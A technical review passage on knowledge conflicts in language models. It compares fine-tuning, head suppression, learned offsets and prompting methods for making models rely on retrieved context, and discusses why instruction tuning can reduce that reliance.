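Si and colleagues tested CANOE on 11 datasets and compared it with models they had fine-tuned in other ways. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on six of the datasets. The supervised model was trained on the same 10,000 examples as CANOE. For summaries and long answers, the score is the share of responses in which a separate checking model found every statement supported by the text.

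| Llama-3-8B (%) | Unmodified | Supervised | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Natural Questions with substituted answers | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| FaithEval, multiple choice with counterfactual passages | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| FollowRAG, real retrieved passages | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| XSum, summaries | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |
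| CLAPNQ, long answers | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 64.9 |

Supervised training and Context-DPO improved the model on the first two datasets, which resemble their training data, but not reliably on the others. Both made it worse at choosing the context's answer from a list of options. Supervised training also reduced its accuracy on real retrieved passages by more than half, though in Qwen2.5-7B accuracy fell only from 45.3% to 41.7%.

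CANOE improved results on every dataset, but its gains were also smaller on tests less like its training data. Si and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and accuracy rose by 14 to 40 points on ConFiQA but by only 3 to 7 on real retrieved passages. The ConFiQA gain is weak evidence of transfer because CANOE's training data uses the same 41 kinds of fact. The long-form and Chinese results are better evidence. In Chinese, Llama-3-8B's score, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 65.2 to 75.3 on questions about several documents and from 42.2 to 65.2 on meeting summaries.

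In this comparison, CANOE used its training prompt, which asks for reasoning before the answer, while the other models got ordinary prompts. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra reasoning, and the main results don't separate this from the effect of training.

Training on data that included counterfactual passages raised average accuracy across the five short-answer datasets from 51.9% to 73.1%. When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual examples with factual ones, accuracy still reached 67.8%, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on counterfactual passages. This fits the KAFT result that clean, relevant passages increase context reliance even when none of them is false. Training on more than about 10,000 examples brought no further improvement.

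Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. On the simple ConFiQA questions, the unmodified Llama-3-8B gives the context's answer 26% of the time according to Huang and colleagues, 36% according to Bi and colleagues and 70% according to Si and colleagues. The papers use different prompts, and their scoring differs because Bi and colleagues reject a response that also mentions the original answer.

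### Suppressing feed-forward blocks and then training

KAFT, Context-DPO and CANOE fine-tune the model without targeting particular components. ParamMute first intervenes on feed-forward blocks selected for their role in factual recall, then fine-tunes the altered model.

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. If *a*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j* and *v*ⱼ the vector that this neuron writes, the block's output is

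*f* = *λ* Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ,

where *λ* is 1 in an ordinary model. Huang and colleagues measured what share of each block's neurons had a positive activation, and compared answers that conflicted with a passage with answers that agreed with it. In Llama-3-8B, more neurons were active for conflicting answers in a group of middle-to-late layers. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B.

They chose the eight blocks with the largest difference and set *λ* to zero, so that these blocks add nothing to the residual stream. This made the conflicting answers less likely, which is evidence that the blocks help produce them. The evidence that the blocks make a model ignore its context is weaker, because the labels describe answers the model gave without seeing the passage. The labels therefore separate questions on which the model's memory was wrong from those on which it was right.

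Training then continues with the eight blocks switched off. Each example consists of a question, a retrieved passage and the correct answer *y*. The loss gives equal weight to the usual term, −log *P*(*y* | *q*, *c*), and to

max(0, *γ* − log *P*(*y* | *q*, *c*) + log *P*(*y* | *q*)).

The second term reaches zero once the passage makes the right answer at least *e*^*γ* times as likely as it is without the passage. Suppose *γ* is 1 and the answer has probability 0.8 with the passage and 0.6 without it. The ratio is 1.33, below the required 2.72. The model could reach the required ratio by lowering the probability without the passage to 0.29, which would make it worse at recalling the answer. After training, the model did become far less certain of the right answers when it had no passage.

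The main test was CoFaithfulQA, a benchmark Huang and colleagues made from six question-answering datasets. Its passages are real and correct, and the test questions are ones the model consistently got wrong from memory. The table gives separate averages over the six parts of CoFaithfulQA and the three parts of ConFiQA.

| Llama-3-8B (%) | CoFaithfulQA: context answers | Memory answers | ConFiQA: context answers | Memory answers |
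|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| COIECD (contrastive decoding) | 62.8 | 10.3 | 60.7 | 14.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 | 66.3 | 9.6 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |
| ParamMute, suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 | – | – |
| ParamMute, training only | 69.5 | 7.0 | – | – |

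ParamMute's rate of answers that followed the context was 2 to 3 points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning. It matched KAFT on this measure on CoFaithfulQA and was slightly behind on ConFiQA, which Huang and colleagues use as a test outside the training domain, but it gave the fewest answers from memory on both benchmarks. KAFT's results also show that its mixture of contexts still works on a much newer model than those it was designed for.

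With the eight blocks switched off and no training, the model answered from the context 68.6% of the time, slightly more often than after supervised fine-tuning. This is a rare comparison of an intervention and fine-tuning on the same model and questions. However, the intervention had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the blocks using CoFaithfulQA, including the questions they then tested the model on. Choosing 8 blocks out of 32 limits how closely the choice can fit the test questions, but without a ConFiQA result for suppression alone, we can't tell how well the intervention transfers.

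Which blocks are suppressed also matters less than the paper's argument suggests. When Huang and colleagues suppressed randomly chosen feed-forward blocks and then trained the model, it still gave context answers 67.7% of the time. Suppressing attention instead gave 68.4%. Suppressing blocks near the bottom of the network was clearly worse, at 62.3%, and context answers dropped sharply once they suppressed ten blocks.

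### Training small offsets for a few heads

LoFiT is closer to activation steering. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, leave all of a model's original weights frozen and train a fixed vector for each of a few attention heads. The method has two steps:

1. Give every head a set of scaling factors and train these on the task, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. Rank the heads by the size of their factors and keep the top 3%.
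2. Discard the scaling factors. Train one offset vector *v* for each chosen head and add it to the head's output *z* at every position, so that *z* becomes *z* + *v*.

LoFiT adds a learned offset *v* to a head's output *z*, which a fixed matrix *W* then maps into the residual stream. Because (*z* + *v*)*W* = *zW* + *vW*, each offset adds the same vector, *vW*, to the residual stream whatever the prompt. Activation steering also adds a fixed vector, but LoFiT learns its vector from examples by gradient descent instead of averaging differences between activations. In Llama-2-7B, LoFiT chooses 32 heads with outputs of 128 numbers each, so the final offsets contain 4,096 trained numbers in total.

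Yin and colleagues used it on truthfulness and reasoning tasks, with at most 500 training examples per task in their main comparison. The task closest to a knowledge conflict is MQuAKE. Each prompt opens with "Imagine that" and an altered fact, followed by a question about something that follows from that fact. For instance, the altered fact might be that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the question might be which country the tower is in. MQuAKE had 134 training questions and 864 test questions.

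The comparison included two steering methods that use vectors without training them. Inference-time intervention (ITI) selects the attention heads whose outputs best distinguish right from wrong answers, then adds the average difference between right-answer and wrong-answer outputs to those heads. Representation engineering (RepE) does something similar to a whole layer. Yin and colleagues also trained offsets for the heads that ITI selects and for randomly chosen heads, which separates the effect of training from the effect of choosing heads.

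| Correct answers on MQuAKE (%) | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| ITI | 49.5 | 34.5 | 40.3 |
| RepE | 54.2 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| ITI's heads with trained offsets | 69.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| Random heads with trained offsets | 65.2 | 71.9 | 67.1 |
| LoFiT | 69.4 | 73.4 | 76.2 |

When heads were chosen by ITI's method, training the vectors instead of averaging them added 20 to 39 points. The choice of heads mattered less. LoFiT's heads beat random ones by 1.5 to 9 points, and ITI's heads did about as well as LoFiT's in two of the three models.

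Trained offsets may raise the score partly by teaching the model to answer in the expected form rather than to accept the altered fact, because these are base models without instruction tuning and the scoring requires an exact match.

The usual lightweight form of fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to chosen weight matrices, written as the product of two narrow matrices. Yin and colleagues report that, across seven tasks, LoFiT performed about as well as LoRA and similar methods with 20 to 200 times fewer trained parameters, and generalized better to data outside the training domain. The MQuAKE result is not evidence for or against better generalization, because its training and test questions have the same form. Every prompt also includes an instruction to accept the altered fact, so a high score doesn't show that the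 model would still ignore an irrelevant passage.

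## Why can instruction tuning make a model rely on its context less?

KAFT, Context-DPO and CANOE train a model specifically to follow its context, while instruction tuning has a broader aim. Goyal, Baek and colleagues found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024) that instruction tuning increases context reliance at first, but that this reliance falls later in the same training run, a pattern they call context-parametric inversion. One would expect the early rise, because many of the instructions come with a text to summarize, search or answer questions about.

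### Following context reliance through a training run

Goyal and colleagues tuned three base models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three public instruction datasets called TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Training lasted for up to two epochs, or passes through the data. Every 50 steps they tested the model on standard benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and on three sets of conflicts:

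- **Biographies.** A program swapped names in the life stories of 500 real people. One passage has Enrico Fermi paint the Mona Lisa, and the question asks who made it.
- **World facts.** ChatGPT wrote false passages for 400 questions. In one, an earthquake destroys much of Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The answers appear at varied positions, because Goyal and colleagues found that earlier machine-written passages were too easy, with the answer mostly near the beginning.
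- **Quotations.** These are the MemoTrap items, such as the proverb that has to end in "heavy".

A response counts as following the context if the context's answer appears in it.

As Llama2-7B was trained on TULU, its context reliance over these sets rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. It rose from 40% to almost 90% on world facts before gradually declining, and from 40% to 70% on quotations before falling. The average benchmark score kept improving long after context reliance had peaked, so it would not have revealed the decline, even though one of the benchmarks, SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. Goyal and colleagues report the same pattern across the three model families and the three datasets.

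A model's context reliance can fall from its peak during tuning and still end above the base model's level, as it did by a small margin in the TULU example. The conference paper's subtitle says that instruction tuning "may not actually improve" context reliance, which is accurate for this example, unlike the stronger "can worsen" that Goyal and colleagues used for a workshop version.

Some of the early rise may come from the model learning to answer questions in the tuning dataset's prompt format. Every test used that format, and the base model had never trained on it. Learning the format can't explain the later fall, because the model had already learned it by then.

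Goyal and colleagues tested whether their prompt or training method caused the fall in context reliance. Reliance still fell when they added the instruction "Answer the question based on the input context only." Most runs used LoRA, but a run that trained all the weights showed the same rise and fall.

The pattern doesn't match ordinary overfitting or forgetting, the usual ways in which extra training harms a model. Overfitting happens when a model sees the same examples too often, but the peak often came well before the end of the first epoch. Performance also improved at first, whereas forgetting steadily lowers performance on unrelated tasks.

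### Which training examples cause the fall?

Instruction tuning can make a model readier to answer from memory, even about facts that are absent from the tuning data. Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama2-7B on Alpaca and tested it with questions about capitals, in which a passage might name Lyon as the capital of France. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention a country or its capital, so the model could have learned facts during tuning that contradict the test passages. When the researchers removed these examples, the model's reliance on context still rose and then fell during tuning.

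A shortage of examples with a context does not seem to explain why the model comes to rely on its context less. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples have a context, and the rest require the model to respond from what it already knows. But tuning on only the examples with a context produced the same rise and fall. So did tuning on SQuAD's training questions, where the passage always contains the answer word for word.

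The important difference between examples was whether the model needed the context to answer. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. In the first, the context says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument Emmy played. The model has no other information about this Emmy, so it has to use the context. They call such an example context-critical. The second example replaces Emmy with Einstein. A model that has already learned that Einstein played the violin can answer correctly without the context, so the context is redundant.

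Context can also become redundant partway through an answer. In training, the model predicts each word of the target response given the correct earlier words. If the context names a country and the instruction asks for its five top goalscorers, the model needs the context for the first name. After that, it can guess the country from the players already listed.

Goyal and colleagues separated the two kinds of example by measuring how well the model could predict each target response without the context. They discarded the 25% of examples whose responses were most predictable and tuned the model on the rest. This time context reliance barely fell. When they applied the same filter to SQuAD, it didn't fall at all. The smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain this, because keeping only Alpaca's examples with a context had discarded far more data, and reliance still fell.

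These passages support the target answer, unlike the noisy passages in the KAFT experiments. They are harmful because the model could have answered without them.

### Why does the effect come late?

Redundant examples are in the data from the start, but they don't reduce context reliance immediately. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that an example changes the weights more when the model does worse on it. At first the model does badly on context-critical examples and well on redundant ones, so the context-critical examples dominate the updates and teach it to use the context. Once the model handles them well, their influence shrinks and the redundant examples dominate. The model can then reduce its loss on the redundant examples further by relying more on memory.

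A small invented calculation makes this concrete. Suppose a model places a share *w* of its attention on the context and 1 − *w* on the subject of the question, which prompts it to recall a fact. The right answer has one rival, and its score is the amount by which it beats that rival. For Emmy, only the context helps, and the score is 2*w*. For Einstein, the context helps equally but memory helps more, so the score is 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*). The right answer's probability is

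*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)),

and the loss is −log *p*. Differentiating the loss shows how strongly each example pulls on *w*. Emmy pulls it towards the context with strength 2(1 − *p*), and Einstein pulls it towards memory with strength 6(1 − *p*).

| Attention on context | Emmy: *p* | Loss | Pull to context | Einstein: *p* | Loss | Pull to memory | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 to context |
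| 0.9 | 86% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.13 to memory |

If each training step moves *w* by 0.8 times the net pull, the first step raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second lowers it to about 0.8. In a conflict where the context's answer scores 2*w* and the memory answer scores 8(1 − *w*), the model would give the context's answer 5% of the time before training, 73% after one step and about 50% after two. Its reliance on context rises and then falls, but remains well above where it began.

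However, *w* falls in this example only because the first step overshoots. With very small steps, *w* would climb to about 0.85, where the two pulls cancel, and stay there.

Goyal and colleagues prove a similar result for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens, for instance "Bangkok" (the context), "Thailand" (the subject) and "capital" (the relation). The scores for the next token are

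*z* = *α*_c *v*(*c*) + *α*_s *v*(*s*) + *α*_r *v*(*r*),

where each *α* is the attention on one of the three tokens and each *v* holds the scores that this token contributes to every possible answer. The main result rests on several assumptions:

- Training changes only the attention, so the model can't learn new facts.
- At the start, the model attends equally to the context and the subject, and not at all to the relation.
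- There are at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones.
- For a redundant example, the subject predicts the answer more strongly than the context does.
- All context tokens share one direction in the model's vector space and all subject tokens share another, and the vectors are otherwise at right angles to each other.

Under these assumptions, the first update shifts attention towards the context, and the second shifts it back towards the subject. When the context conflicts with the model's memory, the context's answer is therefore more probable, relative to the memory answer, after one step than before training or after two steps. The theorem doesn't compare the model before training with the model after two steps, so it doesn't show whether tuning reduces context reliance overall.

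The result is also proved only for some learning rate, chosen to make the first step large enough. Real tuning takes hundreds of much smaller steps. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect redundant examples to start reducing reliance on context, but it can't predict how far that reliance will fall in a real model.

The paper also shows that adding examples that have no context and ask for a known fact increases the pull towards the subject. In a further result, if training can also change the scores *v*, the model starts to memorize the answers to the context-critical examples, so it no longer needs the context to answer those either. Memorization seems more likely to matter when examples are repeated, but context reliance often peaked before the end of the first epoch.

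Some evidence from a real network supports this mechanism. While Llama2-7B trained on Alpaca, its attention to the context, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell. Goyal and colleagues don't treat this as proof, because information from the context spreads to other positions in a deep network, and attention to those positions can also carry it.

### Three ways to limit the fall

Filtering out redundant examples worked best in these experiments, but models tuned on the filtered Alpaca data scored lower on the standard benchmarks than models tuned on all of it. Filtering also requires identifying which part of a prompt is the context, and many instruction datasets don't separate the context from the question.

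The theory suggests adding counterfactual examples, since training on them penalizes a model for answering from memory. Goyal and colleagues mixed passages with substituted names into the tuning data. In Alpaca, they added passages equal to 10% of the original dataset's size. Context reliance improved markedly on the biographies, which also use substituted names, but not on the quotations, and accuracy on SQuAD's ordinary passages dropped from 76% to 62%. In TULU, they added only 1%. Accuracy on SQuAD was almost unchanged, but the added passages did little for the biographies, where context reliance kept declining.

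The drop on SQuAD may be avoidable. KAFT also includes counterfactual passages in its mixture of training contexts, and performance on ordinary passages stayed about the same. However, KAFT used different models and trained them only for question answering.

The last remedy restricts which weights training can change. Goyal and colleagues updated only the query and key matrices, which determine where each attention head attends, to leave the parts of the model more closely linked to storing facts unchanged. This improved reliance on context for the world facts but not for the biographies or quotations, and it can lower benchmark scores.

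Context reliance peaks early in training, so another option is to stop at that point. But the model would then miss the later improvement on the benchmarks, which is the reason for tuning it.

### How the chat template affects reading

A model can also fail to use its context when the context doesn't conflict with the model's memory. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a long, unrelated text and asked the model to retrieve it. The score is the share of the sentence's keywords that appear in the response, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

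They compared the base and official instruct versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The instruct versions normally receive their prompts in a chat template, which uses markers to label which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. With the template, the instruct version recalled less than the base version in six of the eight models, by 0.4 to 15 percentage points, and more in the other two.

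Most of the loss disappeared without the template. In the model with the largest loss, the base version recalled 100% of the keywords, while the instruct version recalled 85% with the template and 99% without it. All eight instruct models did better without the template, though some by less than one point. Instruction tuning had therefore left the ability to find the sentence largely intact, but the models were worse at it with the template, which is the format people use them in.

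Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to attend less to text marked as the user's. In one middle layer, they looked at the attention head that attends most to the user's text. Adding the template reduced this head's attention to the user's text in every model and increased its attention to the assistant's. This reduction also occurred in models that found the sentence every time at these text lengths, so lower attention doesn't necessarily make a model fail to find it.

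They tried to reverse the shift by intervening on one attention head per layer, multiplying its attention to everything outside the user's text by a constant below 1 and rescaling the total. In the chat version of Llama-2-13B, recall was 95.8% without the template and 92.1% with it. The intervention raised the latter to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss. It barely changed results on two question-answering tests. On DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic on facts from a passage, accuracy fell slightly, from 46.2% to 45.8%.

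Their main remedy changes the training instead. They first score each response in the tuning data by how much a small, already tuned model attends to the user's text while processing it:

*s* = (1/|*Y*|) Σ_y max_h Σ_x Att_h(*y*, *x*).

Here *Y* is the response, *y* one of its tokens, *x* a token in the user's text and *h* an attention head in the chosen layer. If *s* is above 0.6, they add a special marker to the end of the instruction. They then train the model on the whole dataset as usual, and it learns to associate the marker with responses that depend on the user's text. A user can then add the marker to any prompt where the response should depend on the text provided.

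Only 10% of examples in the ShareGPT dataset, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM received the marker, which fits the idea that ordinary tuning data does little to train a model to use its context. The table compares ordinary tuning with tuning that uses the marker. MT-Bench tests general helpfulness using GPT-4's ratings of the responses, and higher ratings are better.

| Model and tuning data | Needle recall (%): ordinary | With marker | SQuAD (%): ordinary | With marker | MT-Bench: ordinary | With marker |
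|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ShareGPT | 33.8 | 70.1 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraChat | 98.5 | 97.3 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, WizardLM | 73.8 | 92.5 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ShareGPT | 89.6 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraChat | 100 | 100 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 98.5 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

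The marker helped most where ordinary tuning had hurt the model most. Llama-2-7B's recall doubled on ShareGPT, but its helpfulness rating fell by three-quarters of a point. On SQuAD the gains were consistent but small, at most 2 points for these two models and 3 for TinyLlama-1.1B, the third model tested. On DROP the marker changed accuracy by no more than about a point. Wang and colleagues claim in the abstract of the 2025 conference version that the method doesn't compromise general instruction following. That holds for most of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but the MT-Bench rating fell in three.

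The choice of tuning data affected recall more than the marker did. After ordinary tuning, Llama-2-7B recalled 34% of the keywords when trained on ShareGPT and 98.5% when trained on UltraChat, in texts of the same length. A larger share of UltraChat's examples depend on the user's text. This is consistent with the idea that such examples help a model keep using its context, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

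Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the marker may also stand for other features of the examples that carry it, such as their style. None of their tests involves a conflict between context and memory, so they don't show how the marker affects which one a model relies on. Goyal and colleagues always used the tuning dataset's template, so we can't tell how much of the fall they observed depends on that template.

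### Do instruct models use different attention heads?

Pandere and colleagues, who showed how much a few context heads can matter in three base models, also examined the instruct versions of those models. They gave each base model and its instruct version identical prompts with no chat template, so the template can't account for the differences they found.

Each false fact appears in two forms. The terse form is a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", followed by the beginning of the same sentence for the model to complete. The coherent form is a short passage that adds supporting detail, repeats the false answer several times and ends with a question. There were 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, and more than 60% of them were about which sport an athlete plays.

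| Context reliance (%) | Terse: base | Terse: instruct | Coherent: base | Coherent: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

With the terse sentence, the instruct versions followed the context 41 to 50 points less often. Most of this drop was a shift to answers from memory, not to answers that matched neither source. In Gemma, for example, responses of the latter kind rose only from 0 to 48, about 6% of the prompts. With the coherent passage, the gap almost disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 12 points in Qwen.

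Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models less likely to follow unsupported contradictions in particular. The result fits this conclusion, but the supported and unsupported contradictions also differ in length, repetition and format. Fouilhé and colleagues found that unrelated filler text alone could change the answer in many models. The base models also followed the coherent passages almost every time, which makes it harder to see any difference between a base model and its instruct version.

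Fluent writing alone doesn't stop a tuned model from relying on its memory instead of a passage. Goyal and colleagues' world facts also come as fluent passages, and context reliance on them still fell during tuning. The two results are compatible because Goyal and colleagues measure the fall from a peak during training, while Pandere and colleagues compare the start and end of a much longer process that the developers carried out.

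A larger comparison supports the result for short claims. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 base and instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers expressed each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways, from a plain statement to sarcasm. A model counted as accepting a claim only if it answered yes to the false fact and no to the true one. Instruct models tended to accept fewer claims than base models, although the instruct version of Qwen3-8B accepted more.

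Wording mattered across the models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive, and reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least. Accepting fewer claims can therefore mean that a model is interpreting its context correctly, since someone's belief doesn't prove that London is the capital.

Pandere and colleagues then asked whether tuning had made the model's choice of answer depend on new attention heads or changed the influence of the existing ones. They scored each head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the context's answer and the memory answer, then compared the top-ranked heads before and after tuning. The overlap between two lists is the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share nine heads, the overlap is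 9/11, or about 0.82.

Average overlap was 0.60 in Qwen, 0.74 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma, while random lists would rarely exceed about 0.05. Only two or three heads per model switched between mainly promoting the context's answer and mainly promoting the memory answer. The important heads also stayed in the upper half of the network. Pandere and colleagues therefore describe the change as "gating" rather than "rewiring", meaning that tuning adjusts how strongly the same heads act.

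The connections between components changed more than the heads did. The overlap for connections was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. Before the analysis, Pandere and colleagues had decided to call an overlap above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low, so Llama's is high and the other two are in between. They measured connections only with the terse sentence, so it is unknown how well the connections are preserved for coherent passages.

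Because the scores are estimates from gradients, the researchers checked them in two other ways. Path patching gave similar rankings for the top 20 heads in all six models, though none of the six correlations was statistically significant on its own. The second check, suppressing heads, is more direct. In the instruct models, suppressing five context heads lowered context reliance by 34 points in Gemma, 12 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. The drops were much larger in the base models, but those models also relied on context more to begin with. As a share of its starting level, context reliance fell by 92% in instruct Gemma, compared with 95% in the base version. The corresponding figures were 55% and 64% for Qwen, and 38% and 46% for Llama. The context heads therefore account for nearly as large a share of context reliance after tuning as before.

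Suppressing five memory heads restored only part of the lost context reliance. It worked best in Gemma, where it reversed half of the 50-point drop between the base and instruct versions.

### Would a control found on a base model still work after tuning?

Pandere and colleagues infer that methods such as PH3, which prunes selected heads, should carry over from a base model to its instruct version. Researchers could then study the base model and apply the results to the one people use. But they didn't select heads on a base model and then measure how well pruning them controls the instruct version's reliance on context.

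Their results make such transfer plausible but don't guarantee it. In Qwen, an average overlap of 0.60 means that about a quarter of the heads on each list are missing from the other. The same heads can also need a different strength of intervention after tuning, because tuning changes how strongly they act. Li and colleagues found heads in Gemma-2B whose removal had opposite effects for a bare sentence and a fluent paragraph, so a method that transferred perfectly between models could still fail on a new kind of passage.

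The closest test of transfer used a steering direction that Minder and colleagues found in a fine-tuned model. It also worked in some related models, but not all. Some controls therefore still work in a model that has been trained differently, but each case has to be tested.

### Is it a fault to reject a bare false claim?

Pandere and colleagues regard the instruct models' behavior as reasonable. The single sentence "Messi plays basketball" is false and comes with no evidence, so a model that answers "football" is factually correct. Resisting such claims also offers some protection when an attacker plants a one-line falsehood in a document the model reads. The protection is narrow, since the same models accepted a fluent false passage 88 to 99% of the time.

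The same tendency to reject unsupported claims becomes a problem when a short statement is true and new. For a model trained before the 2026 final, "Spain are the world champions" contradicts what it learned in training just as "Messi plays basketball" does, and neither sentence comes with evidence. Every claim in Pandere and colleagues' test is false, so the test can't show whether tuning makes models better at telling good claims from bad ones or less likely to accept any short claim. Also testing both versions of each model on short, true updates would distinguish these possibilities. In the tests by Kortukov and colleagues, models nearly always accepted a correct document over their own wrong answer, but those were real documents rather than single sentences. Pandere and colleagues suggest that systems that retrieve short facts could expand them with evidence or strengthen the context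 heads.

Whether a model should rely on its context also depends on what the user asked for. If someone asks who painted the Mona Lisa according to a story that names Fermi, "Leonardo da Vinci" is a wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues observed the fall in context reliance even when the prompt told the model to use only the context, and better knowledge of the world does not justify the fall in that case.

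Skepticism also doesn't justify failures where nobody has made a false claim. A user who asks for a saying to end in "heavy" knows that it usually ends in "fonder" and wants a different ending. The sentence that Wang and colleagues hid in the text contradicts nothing the model has learned, so a model that fails to find it is just worse at reading the text.

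## Which approach holds up best across tasks and kinds of context?

Most of the experiments described so far tested a method on the kind of conflict it was designed for. Hagström and colleagues built the CUB benchmark to compare methods on other material as well. They ran seven techniques on 11 language models and three datasets. Each dataset mixes passages that a model should follow with passages it should ignore.

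| | CounterFact | NQ | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Complete a sentence stating a fact | Answer a real search query | Judge a claim true, false or undecided |
| Average passage length | 46 characters | 1,810 characters | 700 characters |
| Gold passage | States the true fact | Wikipedia text with the answer | Evidence that agrees with the fact-checkers' verdict |
| Conflicting passage | States a false fact | The same text with the answer replaced | Evidence that doesn't support the verdict |
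| Irrelevant passage | States an unrelated fact | Other text from the same page | Unrelated evidence |

One NQ question is where the television series *The Crossing* was filmed. The answer in the gold passage is British Columbia, and the conflicting passage is the same text with New York City in its place. The irrelevant passage is the fact box from the show's Wikipedia page, which lists the cast and producers.

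CUB's main measure is the binary context utilisation score (BCU), which looks only at the first token of the model's answer. Over *N* questions it is

BCU = (1/*N*) Σ [predicted token = *t*ᵢ],

where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. For a gold or conflicting passage, *t*ᵢ is the token the passage supports. For an irrelevant passage, it is the token the model predicts when it has no passage at all.

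A model therefore scores well on irrelevant passages by keeping its answer, even a wrong one. Some reasonable replies also count as failures. For example, on *The Crossing*, Qwen2.5-7B begins with "Canada" when it has no passage and with "Information" when given the fact box, probably because it was about to write that the information is missing.

In about 84% of DRUID's conflicting passages, the evidence is insufficient and the response counted as correct is "None". The score on conflicting passages therefore mostly measures whether a model recognizes that the evidence doesn't settle the claim, which is a different skill from choosing the context's answer over a memorized one.

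### Which models, and with what settings?

Several techniques need access to a model's internals or output probabilities, so Hagström and colleagues could not run all of them on every model. They could access three of the models (Command A, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1) only through an online service.

| Technique | Models tested | Cost of tuning | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11 | Low | Low |
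| Fine-tuning | 8 | High | Low |
| PH3 towards context | 6, none above 7B | High | Low |
| PH3 towards memory | 6, none above 7B | High | Low |
| COIECD | 8 | Medium | Medium |
| ACD | 8 | None | Medium |
| Multi-agent | 6, all able to follow instructions | None | High |

The researchers assigned the cost ratings themselves. They rate head pruning as needing as much setup as fine-tuning, because it requires scoring each model's heads with path patching and then tuning the number to prune. The fine-tuning method is a version of KAFT that uses LoRA. In the multi-agent method, a model first judges whether the passage is relevant. If it is, the model answers from it, checks the answer against the passage and revises it if necessary.

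CUB's rule for tuning is to try the options on 198 validation examples from a dataset, a third for each kind of passage, and keep the one with the highest average score. Hagström and colleagues chose prompts and PH3 heads this way, separately for each dataset. They fine-tuned each model once on a mixture from four other datasets, in which about 6% of the examples were counterfactual and 22% had an irrelevant passage. They then ran all three tests with the same weights, so fine-tuning was not adjusted to each dataset as the prompts and PH3 heads were.

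The benchmark thus gives PH3 and prompting an advantage over fine-tuning, and it doesn't test whether one set of pruned heads would work on a second task. The researchers made an exception for COIECD and tuned it on NQ's gold passages. Tuning it for the highest average score had made it ignore the context entirely, since this guarantees a perfect score on irrelevant passages.

### Large gains on single sentences, small ones on longer text

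Each technique's published average covers only the models it could run on, so the averages aren't directly comparable. The table instead averages the published scores over the six models tested with every technique except the multi-agent method: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. It leaves out CounterFact's gold passages, because the unmodified models already score 99% on them, and DRUID's irrelevant passages, because the test set has only about 17.

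| BCU, average over six models (%) | CounterFact: conflicting | Irrelevant | NQ: gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant | DRUID: gold | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50 | 84 | 60 | 53 | 23 | 79 | 30 |
| Prompting | 97 | 74 | 63 | 55 | 25 | 80 | 26 |
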